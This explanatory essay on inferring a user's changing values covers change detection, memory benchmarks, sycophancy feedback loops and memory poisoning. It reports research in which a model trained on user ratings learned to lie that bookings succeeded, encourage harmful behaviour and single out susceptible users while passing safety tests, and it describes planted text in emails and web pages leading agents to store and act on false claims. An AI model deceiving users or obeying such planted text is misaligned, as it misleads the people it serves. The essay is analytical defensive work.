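Even a rough estimate of how often events change people gives a developer somewhere to start. Bayesian change detection combines it with what the person does afterwards:

1. Choose a starting probability that the event changed the preference.
2. Estimate how probable each later choice would be if the preference had changed, and if it had not.
3. Divide the first of these probabilities by the second, and multiply the odds of a change by the result.
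4. Repeat for each new choice.

Suppose an event has a 0.175 chance of having changed one of Ana's preferences. She makes a choice contrary to her old preference with probability 0.8 if it changed and 0.2 if it did not. The starting odds of a change are 0.175/0.825, or 0.21. One contrary choice multiplies the odds by 4, to 0.85, or a probability of 0.46. A second raises the probability to 0.77.

The starting figure of 17.5% is too high for any single preference, though, because it is the share of events that moved several of the six preferences. Those events moved 2.6 preferences on average, so the chance for any one preference is about 0.175 × 2.6/6, or 0.076.

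| Ana's choices since the event | Starting at 0.175 | Starting at 0.076 |
|---|---|---|
| One contrary | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Two contrary | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Three contrary | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Two contrary, one in line with the old preference | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Even 0.076 may be too high. With one such event every two weeks, a preference would have only a 9% chance of surviving 14 months unchanged, which is hard to believe of most preferences, let alone values. Many of the shifts in the surveys were probably noise or short-lived.

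A contrary choice should count for more when the question is clear-cut. The 0.2 chance of a contrary choice without a change in values is at the noisy end of what Keswani and colleagues found. For their clearest comparison, it would be about 0.06. If Ana went against her old preference on a question that clear, and the chance of her doing so after a change were 0.94, that one choice would raise the probability that her values had changed from 0.175 to 0.77, as much as two choices on hard questions.

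The developer also needs much less evidence to infer a change when there is a known event. Without one, the developer might give a change on any particular day a probability of 0.001, and would then need five contrary choices after that day just to reach even odds.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the choices are independent once the developer knows whether the preference changed. Ana's messages from the deadline week violate this assumption because they share a cause. One remedy is to include the deadline as a separate explanation. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% chance that the deadline had no effect on her, a 45% chance that it swayed her only while it lasted, and a 5% chance that it changed her for good. A temporary effect and a lasting one make contrary messages equally likely during the deadline. Even if all fifteen messages went against her old preference, they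 would rule out only the possibility that the deadline had no effect, and a temporary effect would still be nine times as probable as a lasting one.

Her choices after the deadline are what separate the two:

| First choices after the deadline | Probability of a lasting change |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 |
| One in line with the old preference | 0.03 |
| One contrary | 0.31 |
| Two contrary | 0.64 |
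| Three contrary | 0.88 |

Three choices in an ordinary week are therefore better evidence of whether the change will last than any number of messages from the deadline. Until those choices are available, the developer can weight both explanations by their probability. If Ana's score was 7 before and would be 2 after a lasting change, a 0.10 probability of a lasting change gives an estimate of 6.5 for how she will rank family and career once the deadline is over. That estimate is more useful for advice about next month than the 2 she scored last week.

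The method also weights old records. If a change would make a record useless as evidence of Ana's present values, the record's weight should be the probability that no change has happened since it was made. Before any new evidence arrives, if the chance of change is the same at each event, that probability shrinks by a constant factor per event. This is exponential discounting by events instead of days. Unlike a fixed discount, change detection then raises or lowers the weight depending on what Ana does next.

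### Whether language models notice a change

An assistant reading Ana's messages first has to recognise that an event matters. HorizonBench, which Li and colleagues built alongside their survey, tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations, averaging about 163,000 tokens. When a life event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, one user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. The model has to choose the reply that suits the user now from five options. If the preference has changed, one of the other options suits the old preference.

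The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the full history. When a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the outdated option more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. On average, it made up 29.2% of their wrong answers instead of 25%.

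This bias is consistent but small. The models averaged 25.1% accuracy on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that had not, so most of their errors had nothing to do with change. The bias was stronger in shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks and outdated options made up 47.7% of wrong answers. Long histories are therefore not the only cause of the bias. The models also did not simply choose whichever preference came up more often. In most histories the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, but this did not reliably make the models more accurate.

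Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about changed preferences less accurately when given only part of the history. It scored 52.1% with the full history, 42.8% with the ten most recent turns, and 40–42% with the ten turns most similar to the question. Selecting by similarity fails because a conversation about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event behind the change for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. This is a serious problem for retrieval rules like the one in *Generative Agents*, because the event that explains a change may be neither recent nor similar to the question, and then only its importance score can bring it into the prompt.

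Li and colleagues then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions, varying the information they received:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

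The models did no better when they received only the right conversations, so finding those conversations was not the problem. One sentence from the user stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. For GPT-6 Astra, a paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well, and an irrelevant sentence in the same place made no difference. For Gemini 4 Argon, the irrelevant sentence raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the paraphrase by 6.7, so this model's gain is harder to interpret. Both models did worse when they took notes, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed.

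Given the old preference and what the user had said about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. But real events seldom point so clearly to a single new preference, and 59% of the benchmark's questions are about preferences that have changed. Tuning an assistant to do well on these questions might therefore teach it to expect change too often. Ana, for example, might still enjoy a Socratic discussion after becoming a chief executive.

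A second benchmark covers facts and routines as well as preferences. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. For each scenario, the model answers three kinds of question:

- **Direct:** Does the user still cycle to work?
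- **Misleading:** Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Practical:** Can you suggest a commute for this week?

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2% of the time overall. When the new remark was about the same thing as the old one, such as where the user lived, it answered 92% of direct questions correctly but only 30% of misleading ones. When it had to work out a consequence, as with the broken leg, it answered 69% of direct questions and 14% of misleading ones correctly. So a model may correctly identify a memory as out of date when asked directly, yet still answer as if it were current when the user assumes it is. Some of the intended inferences are weak, though. One scenario treats finding a bark scorpion in a boot as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling.

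Most memory systems did no better than GPT-4o-mini, the small model they ran on, which scored 8.7%. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. Its rule for direct conflicts doesn't help here, because news of a broken leg doesn't directly contradict an entry about a bicycle. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the outdated entry among its closest matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

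Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that revises old memories immediately when new information arrives. It searches for entries that the information might affect, including ones on other topics, and labels each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. Using the same small model, it scored 68.0% overall. It answered about 90% of direct questions correctly and 75–78% of misleading ones, while the small model alone had answered none of the misleading ones correctly. On practical questions it scored 32–43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55–71%. The overall score may overstate CUPMem's performance because the same team designed the benchmark and the prototype, but the result supports working out the consequences of an event when it happens instead of relying on retrieving the right records later.

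*MEME*, by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests whether a memory system that learns a fact has changed also updates the facts that depend on it, and whether it detects that an answer has become uncertain. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking which memories depend on which, and notes that an outdated memory can remain valid as a record of the past.

### Reinterpreting old records

In all of these cases, an event changes what an old record is evidence of, which no decay rate can do. Suppose Ana's interview, with an average score of 7, and a year of Saturday shifts, with an average of 2, have equal total weight. The estimate is 4.5. Halving the weight of the shifts raises it to 5.3, and discarding them raises it to 7. Then Ana mentions that her partner lost a job just over a year ago and that she has been working Saturdays to cover the mortgage. The shifts now look like something she did for her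 family, and the developer might score them 8. The estimate becomes 7.5, so the shifts now raise it above the interview's 7, whereas reweighting the original scores could only change how far the shifts lowered it.

An event can also make older records more relevant than newer ones. Once Ana's partner finds work, her records from before the job loss may describe her life better than those from last month. Similarly, the cyclist with the broken leg probably still likes cycling and will need the old advice again in the spring. An age factor that only ever falls can't represent this. It helps to ask what the event changed:

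| Event | What it changes | What to do with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ana breaks a leg | What she can do | Set aside records of her routines until she recovers |
| A deadline | How she acts for a week | Count the week as roughly one record, and wait for the next |
| Her partner loses a job | The reasons for her behaviour | Score the shifts again |
| A parent's illness makes her rethink her career | Her values | Give older records less weight, but only on family and career |

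The model needs to keep old records, with their dates and circumstances, because it can't reinterpret what it has deleted or reduced to a single score.

A developer, or an automated language model, can too easily explain away almost any awkward record by finding a suitable event. A new interpretation should therefore predict something that the old one does not. If Ana worked Saturdays only for the money, she should stop soon after her partner is earning again. If she carries on, the original score of 2 was probably closer to the truth. The developer could also ask her why she took the shifts, since a single sentence from the user helped the models in HorizonBench a lot.

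## Evidence the model has itself shaped

Once an assistant has advised Ana for a few months, many of her records are responses to what it showed her. For example, it might suggest weekend shifts because it estimates that she puts her career first. If she takes one, her calendar gains a record that the estimate helped produce.

### How the loop works

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. The model estimates what Ana values.
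2. The assistant picks suggestions, arguments and reminders that fit the estimate.
3. These change what Ana sees, and so what she does and says.
4. The system stores her response as fresh evidence and updates the estimate.

In the last step, the system mistakenly attributes Ana's response to her values alone, when it also depends on what the assistant showed her.

Suppose Ana values family and career equally, so her true score is 5, but the model's starting estimate is 4.8. In each round the assistant makes a batch of family-friendly and career-friendly suggestions. At an estimate of 5, half would be family-friendly. That share falls by two percentage points for every tenth of a point the estimate is below 5, because the assistant favours suggestions it predicts she will accept. Ana accepts 80% of each kind. The system scores each accepted family-friendly suggestion as 10 and each accepted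 career-friendly one as 0, and ignores refusals.

In the first round, 46% of the suggestions are family-friendly, so the accepted ones average 4.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new estimate is 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 4.76. In the second round, the family-friendly share is 45.2%, the average is 4.52 and the estimate falls to 4.71.

| Round | Estimate, learning rate 0.05 | Estimate, learning rate 0.2 | Family-friendly share of the next batch, learning rate 0.2 |
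|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.80 | 4.80 | 46% |
| 5 | 4.74 | 4.50 | 40% |
| 10 | 4.67 | 3.76 | 25% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 0.64 | 0% |

Ana hasn't changed at all, but with the higher learning rate the model ends up treating her as someone who almost always puts work first. Until the family-friendly share reaches zero, the error follows a simple rule:

new error = old error × (1 + η(k − 1))

Here η is the learning rate and k, which is 2 in this example, is how far the recorded responses move for each point of error in the estimate. The error shrinks by itself if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Heavier weight on recent data speeds up the growth. Counting all rounds equally would slow it but not stop it.

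Even when k is exactly 1, the loop does damage. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples generated to fit it. If they treat these as independent evidence and update by Bayes' rule, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ the original evidence and d₁ the chatbot's example. The examples match what the person already expects, so on average people learn nothing from them, yet each person grows more confident. The same can happen to a model learning about Ana. Suppose it starts with a 60% probability that a user puts family first. In each round it acts on either that hypothesis or the alternative, with probability equal to its belief in each, and gets responses that fit whichever it acted on. After many rounds it will be nearly certain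 about every user and will have labelled about 60% of them family-first, whatever they actually value.

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers by talking to a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When the chatbot showed random examples of the rule, 29.5% of participants found it, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot behaved as it does by default. The learners were people, so the experiment supports the argument about models only by analogy.

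### Who moved: the model, Ana or both

Suppose the estimate of Ana's score has fallen from 5 to 3 since she started using the assistant. There are three possible explanations:

| What happened | Ana's own score | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate moved | Still 5 | Her answers away from the assistant still average 5 |
| The assistant moved Ana in a way she would reject | 3 | Her answers have moved, and she objects when she sees what the assistant showed her |
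| Ana learned something and changed her mind | 3 | Her answers have moved, and she stands by the change after seeing how it came about |

Value drift covers the top two rows, where the estimate or the person changes in a way the person would not endorse on reflection. In the bottom row, the assistant might have pointed out that Ana's savings would last only two months, after which she decided to work more for a while. A model that was not updated to reflect that decision would be out of date.

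In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so developers should govern this influence instead of pretending to avoid it. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good evidence and protected from manipulation, and to leave the person with more power over their own life. These criteria are sensible, but later approval alone does not justify a change, as in Pettigrew's example of Deborah. The table therefore includes the question of whether Ana still approves once she knows what the assistant did.

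### Training on users' ratings

A model influences its own evidence most directly when it trains on the user's ratings, since it can raise them by changing the user's reaction instead of giving better advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings if the assistant admitted it, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them.

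Only some people would reward such behaviour, so the researchers also ran a test in which 2% of the simulated therapy users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity barely changed.

The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety data made the models score better on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

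Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues expect that training separate parameters for each user would make the problem worse, which is a reason for caution about fitting a model to Ana with her thumbs-up ratings.

A milder version happened in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the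 main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

This was a weighting error, and the tests before release failed to stop it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial shared a bias with the training data.

People like agreement, so they rate agreeable replies higher. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies about a conflict were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and were more likely to want to use the AI again. If Ana's assistant told her that her partner was being unreasonable about the weekend shifts, a high rating from her would be poor evidence that she values work over her partner.

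### Memory and agreement

Memory can contribute to the feedback loop without training, because what a system stores about a user shapes its later answers. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They also gave models ten accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

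| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the raw conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

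The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of their larger effect. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, so some of its increase has little to do with knowing the person. All five models date from 2025. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests memory does not always make a model more agreeable. OpenAI likewise said it had no evidence of a broad effect, although memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases.

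*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on questions where a stored belief or trait could bias the answer. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure does not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) compared answers to factual questions with and without stored memories of what the user believed or liked. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly. With each of seven memory systems, it answered 56–63% correctly, and the share of answers that wrongly followed the user's memory rose from 19% to 32–43%. An assistant that remembers Ana's belief that long hours always lead to promotion might therefore repeat it to her as fact. If she then works longer hours, the system will probably record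 a stronger commitment to her career.

### How far assistants change people's views

The best evidence on slow influence suggests it can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom assistant. After four weeks of normal use, one group got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation on the subject at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

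The covert version had few chances to argue. Even after the researchers added prompts to discuss economic topics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. Ana's assistant has more chances, because she asks about work and family all the time. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

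*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgments were still present 14–16 days after the conversation, though only 47 people completed the study. The researchers tested only moral judgments, not real decisions, so the title overstates the evidence for changes in values generally.

Personalisation seems to matter less than many people fear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of an intake survey, and a third's knew nothing about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent, to the same extent in all three groups. In an exploratory analysis, however, people's disclosures grew faster with the chatbot that remembered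 them. This gives that chatbot more evidence about the user, but the evidence comes from conversations it has helped to shape.

Assistants may also change whom people turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, though the experiments only tested a choice made immediately afterwards. If Ana takes her worries to the assistant instead of her sister, the developer gains records but loses a source of advice independent of the model.

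However, sycophantic AI advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which tested 1,500 participants on 30 kinds of decision. On average, participants seemed to discount the flattery and use the information that came with it. An assistant that tells Ana what she wants to hear may therefore still teach her something.

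### Is drift inevitable?

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, May 2026) argues that drift is built into long conversations because an assistant's replies contain guesses about the user, which stay in the conversation and become the basis for later guesses. Over time, the user's latest message matters less. In Yao's example, an exhausted user keeps refusing to write a report, but the assistant takes the fact that they are still talking as a sign that they want to finish it. Yao claims that corrections can slow this process but never reverse it unless the user stops or clears the conversation.

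The paper is a conceptual argument without data, but its premise that old guesses keep their influence has some support. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the model answered 53% of questions correctly when the memory system Mem0 retrieved only a user's updated preference, and 26% when it also retrieved the old one. The comparison is rough because the questions were different in the two cases. It also suggests that a system that stops retrieving outdated entries could undo some of the drift without ending the conversation.

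Yao also claims that drift would remain even if the user were perfectly rational. Yao's only support is a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user starts out undecided about a fact and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. With probability π, it picks whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a true piece of evidence at random. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

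The user was rational but assumed that the chatbot was impartial. When this was true (π = 0), the user almost never became 99% sure of the falsehood. When the chatbot was always sycophantic (π = 1), this happened in half of the runs, and in the rest the user became convinced of the truth. False certainty was much rarer when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. It was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but less of a problem at higher values because the flattery became easy to spot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also reduced false certainty but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to tell.

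The simulation shows that rationality doesn't fully protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot, but not that drift remains once sycophancy is gone. It also concerns a user's belief about the world, whereas Yao's drift is in the assistant's model of the user. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot has no such model and reacts only to the opinion the user has just stated, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring the latest message. Yao's mechanism is plausible, but the claim about rational users still lacks evidence.

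### Remedies and their costs

To correct for the assistant's influence, a developer needs a record of what the assistant showed. Suppose the assistant makes 40 family-friendly and 60 career-friendly suggestions, and Ana accepts 80% of each. Counting only the 32 and 48 acceptances gives her a score of 4. Dividing each count by the number of suggestions of that kind shows that she accepts both equally often, so her score should be 5. The record takes up storage and reduces Ana's privacy somewhat, because it must include the options the assistant offered and its wording as well as her reply. The correction also stops working if the assistant no longer offers one kind of suggestion, as in the later rounds of the simulation.

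The developer can **give prompted agreement less weight**, because someone who accepts 80% of suggestions reveals more by refusing one than by accepting one. In the same example, Ana refuses 8 family-friendly suggestions, which count towards career, and 12 career-friendly ones, which count towards family. If each acceptance gets a quarter of the weight of a refusal, the totals are 32/4 + 12 = 20 for family and 48/4 + 8 = 20 for career, so her score is again 5. The right ratio depends on how readily she agrees in general, which the developer could estimate from suggestions unrelated to work or family. This weighting makes the score less precise, because it reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 64.

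A written instruction to be careful with memories is a cruder way to do this. Xiang and colleagues found that such an instruction made DeepSeek-V4-Flash much better at handling conflicts between memory and evidence if it had the full conversation, but lowered its accuracy on questions that called for personalisation by 13–21 percentage points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made it less accurate on average.

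The assistant could keep some evidence free of personalisation by choosing a tenth of its suggestions at random. Adding these to the other records would not stop the loop in the simulation, because k would fall only from 2 to 1.8. The developer would have to give the random suggestions more than half of the total weight, or could keep them separate and use them to check the main estimate. With 50 random and 50 personalised suggestions, the difference between Ana's acceptance rates for the two kinds would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the check could reveal a large error but not a small one.

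Random suggestions are also less useful to Ana, and she may lose patience. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, 16.1% of the people shown random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. The developer could limit random suggestions to low-stakes questions, or occasionally ask her, outside the assistant, about her values.

**The developer needs a dated baseline.** Unpersonalised answers show Ana's current values, but telling whether the assistant changed them also requires answers from before she used it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a suitable design, in which 124 people judged moral dilemmas alone, then with a model a week later, and then alone again two weeks after that. The last round separates lasting changes from those that depend on the model being present.

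A baseline can still mislead without a comparison group. If Akbulut and colleagues had studied only personalised chatbots, they could have blamed personalisation for changes that also occurred without it. The developer could give some users an unpersonalised assistant for comparison, though this would serve them less well. If changes in people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each group has 400 users, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average changes would be about 0.1 points, so the developer could detect a small average effect. But a change of 1.5 points in Ana alone could easily have happened without personalisation.

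Such comparisons also take longer than most studies run. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled studies typically last weeks, and that people may use chatbots differently when they know they are being studied.

**Asking for reflection later.** OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Delayed ratings like those in BITE can catch advice that turned out badly. They are worse at catching the assistant's influence, because the changes in moral judgments and in attitudes to social media both lasted weeks. If the assistant has changed Ana's mind, she may sincerely approve of its advice a month later.

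The question should therefore include what the assistant did. The assistant could tell Ana that it has suggested 40 weekend shifts and three family outings since March, and ask whether that balance suits her. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about preferences also helps form them, so the developer should record the question with her reply.

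## Evidence planted or altered by others

Other people, as well as the assistant, can influence Ana's records. The assistant may read her emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and web pages, and any of these can contain claims about what she wants that she didn't write. If the assistant stores such a claim as a fact about her, the model counts it as evidence of her values. Security researchers call this memory poisoning when someone plants the claim on purpose.

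The authorship factor in each record's weight is meant to protect against planted or altered evidence. To set it, the developer needs to know where the record came from and through which channel it arrived.

### How outside text becomes a fact about the user

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes into an agent's long-term memory:

- The outside text asks the agent to remember something, and the agent complies.
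- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and it judges that the text qualifies.
- The agent condenses a long session into a summary, and the text survives.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that came from the text.

Summaries can easily lose track of where a claim came from. A language model receives the user's words, emails and search results as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably tell which part came from whom. Instructions for writing summaries seldom require it to keep sources separate, so "According to an email, Ana wants more shifts" can become "Ana wants more shifts". Summaries also tend to keep whatever comes up often, so a claim that someone has repeated across several documents looks important.

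Dash and colleagues tested planted content on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same language model. The content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once in memory, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. OpenClaw has to search its memory, whereas HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session and saves information more readily. These features help an agent remember its user, but they also made HERMES easier to mislead. The study tested only one language model, so the exact rates may not hold for others.

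The best of four existing filters for malicious instructions detected 84% of attacks that contained explicit signs of manipulation, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting that filter to memory poisoning did not improve its overall detection rate.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems on 155 long task sequences, planting a single item in something the agent read. In sequences that stayed within one field, such as banking or travel, four systems stored some version of the item about 98% of the time, and the fifth, Mem0, did so 61% of the time. The agent later acted on the item in 15–46% of runs, depending on the system. These rates rose to 30–71% when the researchers tailored the item to each system.

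A long genuine history gave some protection. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted item affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With one system, Letta, the agent never acted on the item, but with another, Memora, it still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found similar weaknesses in assistants that handle email and calendars. Across five memory designs, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on them about 60% of the time.

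### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried this on real users. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The attempts came from 31 real businesses in fields including health, finance and legal services. The businesses hid the requests behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page.

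Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours it had seen earlier no longer worked. Still, an assistant that stores such a request will treat it as the user's own preference. If a recruitment site got Ana's assistant to prefer its advice, the stored entry would contain nothing about family or career. But she would see more job offers, and her responses to them would enter her records as evidence of ambition.

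### Why a planted claim can look like a change of mind

Suppose the assistant has recorded that Ana puts family first, and a new sentence says she wants every available shift. She may have changed her mind, she may mean only this month, she may be joking after a bad day, or someone else may have written the sentence. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) point out in *CAPTURE* that the words can be identical in all four cases.

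Many systems use a simple rule to decide which evidence to accept. A system that favors the newest claim adapts quickly when Ana's values change, but an attacker can mislead it just as quickly. A system that accepts only what comes through the user's own channel blocks a planted email, but it rejects evidence of a genuine change that arrives in a meeting summary. It also treats text that someone else wrote as Ana's own if she pastes it in.

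Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only the time since evidence last supported the old belief and the channel the new claim came through.

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − δ

False acceptances are the share of planted claims that the rule accepts, and false rejections are the share of genuine changes that it rejects. δ measures how far planted claims differ from genuine changes on those two facts when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It ranges from 0, where the two look the same, to 1, where they never overlap.

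The limit follows from the definition of δ. Any rule's acceptance rate for genuine changes exceeds its acceptance rate for planted claims by at most δ. The first rate is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and the second is the false acceptance rate. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.6, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.4. A developer could accept 10% of planted claims and reject 30% of Ana's genuine changes, or accept 20% and reject 20%, but no rule could get both rates down to 10%.

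The researchers estimated δ at about 0.34 on 480 matched pairs of simulated histories, one with a genuine change and one with a planted claim. At that value, the share of planted claims accepted plus the share of genuine changes rejected is at least 66%. A provenance filter accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, a total of about 66%. This matches the estimated minimum, so adding recency to the filter could not have reduced the total on these pairs. However, the estimate is for one style of attack, and matching made the two histories in each pair unusually hard to tell apart.

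The limit doesn't apply to a rule that uses more information. The researchers also trained a classifier on the full history of each interaction. That history can show whether Ana has gone back and forth on the question before, or whether other evidence had pointed the same way. The classifier was right on 83.5% of the pairs held back for testing, so its two error rates added up to only 33%. An attacker who can see the conversation may learn to imitate some of these patterns too.

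### How CAPTURE handles a new claim

CAPTURE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, uses the history in this way. A small language model first extracts the claim, the situations it covers and how long it seems meant to last. A second trained component, the gate, then chooses among six actions:

| Action | When it would suit Ana |
|---|---|
| Keep the old belief | She jokes about moving into the office |
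| Add a new belief | She mentions for the first time that she wants to learn to sail |
| Narrow the old belief | She wants shorter answers, but only at work |
| Revise the old belief | She says clearly, on separate occasions, that she now puts work first |
| Quarantine the claim | An email says that she no longer wants reminders of family events |
| Ask her | The gate's probabilities are spread too evenly over the other actions |

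Without narrowing, a memory must either ignore a true remark or apply it everywhere. When simulated users had different preferences in different situations, CAPTURE narrowed the old belief 71% of the time. A memory that replaced old claims with new ones did the equivalent 4% of the time.

CAPTURE stores beliefs in three layers, each with its own rate of exponential decay. The clock restarts whenever new evidence supports the belief. Before a learned adjustment, confidence falls as follows:

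| Layer | Decay rate per day | Left after 7 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values | 0.01 | 93% | 74% | 1.5% |
| Preferences tied to a situation | 0.1 | 50% | 5% | Almost nothing |
| Passing goals | 0.5 | 3% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

If the system files Ana's deadline messages as passing goals, they fade within days and don't change its estimate of her stable values. The separate rates seem to help. When the researchers let the system learn all three, the rates converged on about 0.08, and the system followed genuine changes 3.1 percentage points less often.

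But even the slowest rate is too fast for a value that Ana seldom talks about. The researchers chose the rates using simulated histories of 12–20 events, typically about eight hours apart, which contain little evidence about how values change over time. A developer should use the same layers but choose different rates.

A quarantined claim stays in the memory, but the assistant cannot use it in an answer. Its confidence decays at 0.135 a day, reaching 15% after two weeks. The system then removes the claim from active memory unless other evidence has supported it. Of the planted claims that CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way.

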